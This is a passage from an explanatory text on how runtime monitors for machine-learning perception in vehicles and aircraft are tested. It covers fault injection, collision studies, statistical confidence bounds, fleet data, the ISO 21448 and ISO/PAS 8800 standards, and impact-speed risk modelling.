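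Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the measures to a network that finds runways in images. They treated every error as equally hazardous. Without a monitor, the network was wrong on 20 per cent of 2,212 simulated images. They tried three monitors, and the shares below are calculated from their results.

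| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude outside the intended range | 23% | 20% |
| Unusual brightness, saturation, detail or edges | 20% | 19% |
| Unusual values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would have the same figure in both columns, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance on these images. The third was clearly better but caught only a fifth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

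They then artificially degraded the images. With strong noise, the second monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, which its safety gain alone would not have shown.

### Fault injection step by step

Dangerous errors are rare in ordinary driving, so testers create them deliberately. This is called fault injection:

1. Choose an error, including its type, size, starting time and duration. For example, remove a pedestrian from the object list for 2 seconds.
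2. Insert it at the perception module's output, so that the monitor and the planner receive the altered list.
3. Run the closed loop, in which the car reacts to the list and its movement changes what the sensors measure next. A fixed recording cannot show this.
4. Record whether and when the monitor raised an alarm, how close the car came to other road users, and the speed of any impact.
5. Repeat the scenario without the monitor, and then both ways without the error.

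Running a scenario with the error but no monitor shows whether the error is dangerous, and running it with the monitor but no error shows whether the monitor raises false alarms. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes replaying scenarios with and without the monitor to measure both added safety and unnecessary interventions.

Earlier tools inserted faults at other points. According to Possenti and colleagues, one called AVFI corrupts the camera or lidar input, the neural network, or hardware and software components inside a driving simulator. Their toolkit also works on raw sensor data. It has 94 routines for simulating faults such as dead pixels or lost lidar packets, with four levels of severity, and it labels every faulty frame.

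Where testers insert an error affects which monitors they can evaluate. If they delete a pedestrian from the object list, the lidar data that a monitor uses for comparison stay clean, so the monitor catches the miss easily. Real fog may degrade both the detector's input and the monitor's. Testing for such common-cause failures requires corrupting the sensor data. Adding a false object to the list is also a weak test of a monitor that relies on confidence scores, because the tester has to invent the object's score.

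### The hallucination-injection study

Nascimento and colleagues inserted errors at the module's output in 9,661 simulated runs and compared these runs with 8,695 that had no inserted errors. The car had to find a gap between five vehicles that were travelling on a crossing street at up to 54 km/h and had the right of way. About 1 per cent of the runs without inserted errors ended in a collision.

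| Inserted error | Odds of a collision compared with baseline |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delayed perception | 1.8 times |
| Distances too long or too short | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The effects depended on the scene. Rotating positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

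These figures probably understate the danger of each error. In half of the experimental conditions, a single random draw at the start of each run determined whether the software would insert a lasting error, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. With about the same number of runs at each of the five probabilities, roughly 82 per cent of those runs contained no inserted error. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors were actually active.

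The change in the smallest distance to another vehicle is also hard to explain by the errors. This distance averaged 8.6 metres in the baseline runs and was 1.6 metres shorter when the probability of an error was 1 per cent, but only 1.8 metres shorter at 50 per cent. Something else may have differed between the baseline runs and the runs with errors. The collision odds are more convincing evidence that the errors had an effect, because they did not change significantly at 1 or 5 per cent and rose to 8.5 times the baseline at 50 per cent.

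The study covered one junction with a simplified controller and did not test a monitor. Its ranking suggests that a monitor at a similar junction should be best at finding missed vehicles and blind regions.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a monitor fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean test 5 per cent of the time follows from

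(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a monitor catches all n injected errors, its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 3,000 errors, the bound is 0.1 per cent. A single failure in the same test raises it to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16 per cent.

Werling and colleagues use a different estimate, (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which is an average rather than an upper limit. For 1,000 clean trials it gives 0.1 per cent, whereas the 95 per cent bound is 0.3 per cent. In one of their examples, a vehicle standing partly in the lane appears once every 50 hours, and the system is allowed to miss only one in 2 million. Showing this directly takes about 2 million clean trials by their formula and 6 million by the 3 ÷ n rule. They consider road tests and test-track trials on that scale infeasible, so they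 test redundant channels separately, which works only to the extent that the channels fail independently.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If testers run one scene 3,000 times with tiny changes, they learn about little more than one scene. The bound also covers only the kinds of error they injected. Suppose the 3,000 errors were all missed or false objects, but 10 per cent of the dangerous errors on the road are merged objects, which the monitor never catches. The monitor then fails on at least 10 per cent of dangerous errors, a hundred times the bound.

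### Injected errors and fleet logs

Testers choose how often to inject each type of error, so a test score has to be reweighted by how often each type occurs in real use. If testers inject six types equally often and the monitor catches every error of five types but only 40 per cent of the sixth, it catches 90 per cent of the injected errors. If the sixth type accounts for half of the errors on the road, the monitor catches only 70 per cent of road errors.

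Fleet logs can supply the frequencies, but they are incomplete. A missed object leaves a trace only if the driver intervened, another sensor detected it or the car hit it. Crash reports are even more selective. Nascimento and colleagues list reported misses by Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and Tesla cars and unexpected braking by Teslas, which shows that the error types are realistic. The researchers do not compare the numbers with their simulations, because the reports do not account for how far each fleet drove.

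Werling and colleagues use fleet data to make tests more realistic. In their example, logs provide distributions of how far other vehicles intrude into the lane, at what angle, and how fast the car is going. Engineers draw 1,000 random combinations from these distributions and re-enact them on a test track. Werling and colleagues also recommend monitoring the fleet after release. In one example, a team works around the clock to analyse every emergency stop the system makes, and can switch the system off on stretches of road where such stops cluster.

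### What the standards cover

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the errors of a detector that works as built, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 aims for the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in the specification or limits in the performance of the electronics and software. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not cybersecurity threats. It includes chapters on evaluating the residual risk, deciding on release and observing the system in operation. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

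ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to Werling and colleagues, it shifts the focus from program code to training data and development tools. They find a gap in all three documents for cars that drive without supervision. ISO 21448 recommends turning an acceptable risk for the whole car into testable targets for each component but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already done it. A team testing a monitor therefore has to work out for itself what share of errors the monitor must catch.

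Dario and colleagues cite a 2024 concept paper by the European aviation safety agency, EASA, on machine learning that assists or works with people. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a trained component is meant to work, including limits on environment, place and time of day. Dario and colleagues also name EASA among the authorities that stress the need to detect inputs unlike the training data. Their experiment included a monitor for each idea, and these were the two that did barely better than chance on ordinary images. Defining the conditions was also difficult. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset fell within the limits they used on position and attitude.

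### Treating errors as continuous quantities

Most tests record a detection as a success or a failure. Werling and colleagues instead treat many errors as continuous quantities, such as the distance at which a sensor channel first locates an obstacle correctly. Under a fixed limit, a slightly late detection would count as a total failure, even though the car could still brake and reduce the speed of impact.

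Suppose a car travels at 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Three channels detect a stopped vehicle at 40, 25 and 0 metres, where 0 means a miss. With two-of-three voting, the middle value counts:

- distance left when braking starts = 25 − 16.7 × 0.5 = 16.7 m
- impact speed = √(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 16.7) = 6.7 m/s

The car needed 28 metres to stop in time and had less, so it hit at 6.7 metres per second. A pass-or-fail test would record this as a failure and count it as a full-speed impact, which is far more likely to injure someone severely.

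The framework fits a statistical model to the detection distances from the track tests and treats complete misses separately. A program then draws 100,000 random encounters, calculates the impact speed in each and converts it into a probability of injury. In the worked example, which uses illustrative values, the result was 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. That is over seven times the limit for all scenarios combined, which was the human drivers' rate of 0.15.

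In one channel, the measured factors explained only about half of the variation in detection distance, and the model treats the rest as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Very short detection distances matter most for safety, but 1,000 trials contain few of them, so the estimate depends on whether that shape holds at the extremes.

The simulation also shows where a change would help. Speed was the largest source of risk in the example, partly because the channels detected the obstacle later at higher speeds. A shorter confirmation time would have reduced the delay but caused more false braking, and a lower top speed would have made the system much less useful. The engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because the obstructing vehicles came from congestion there.
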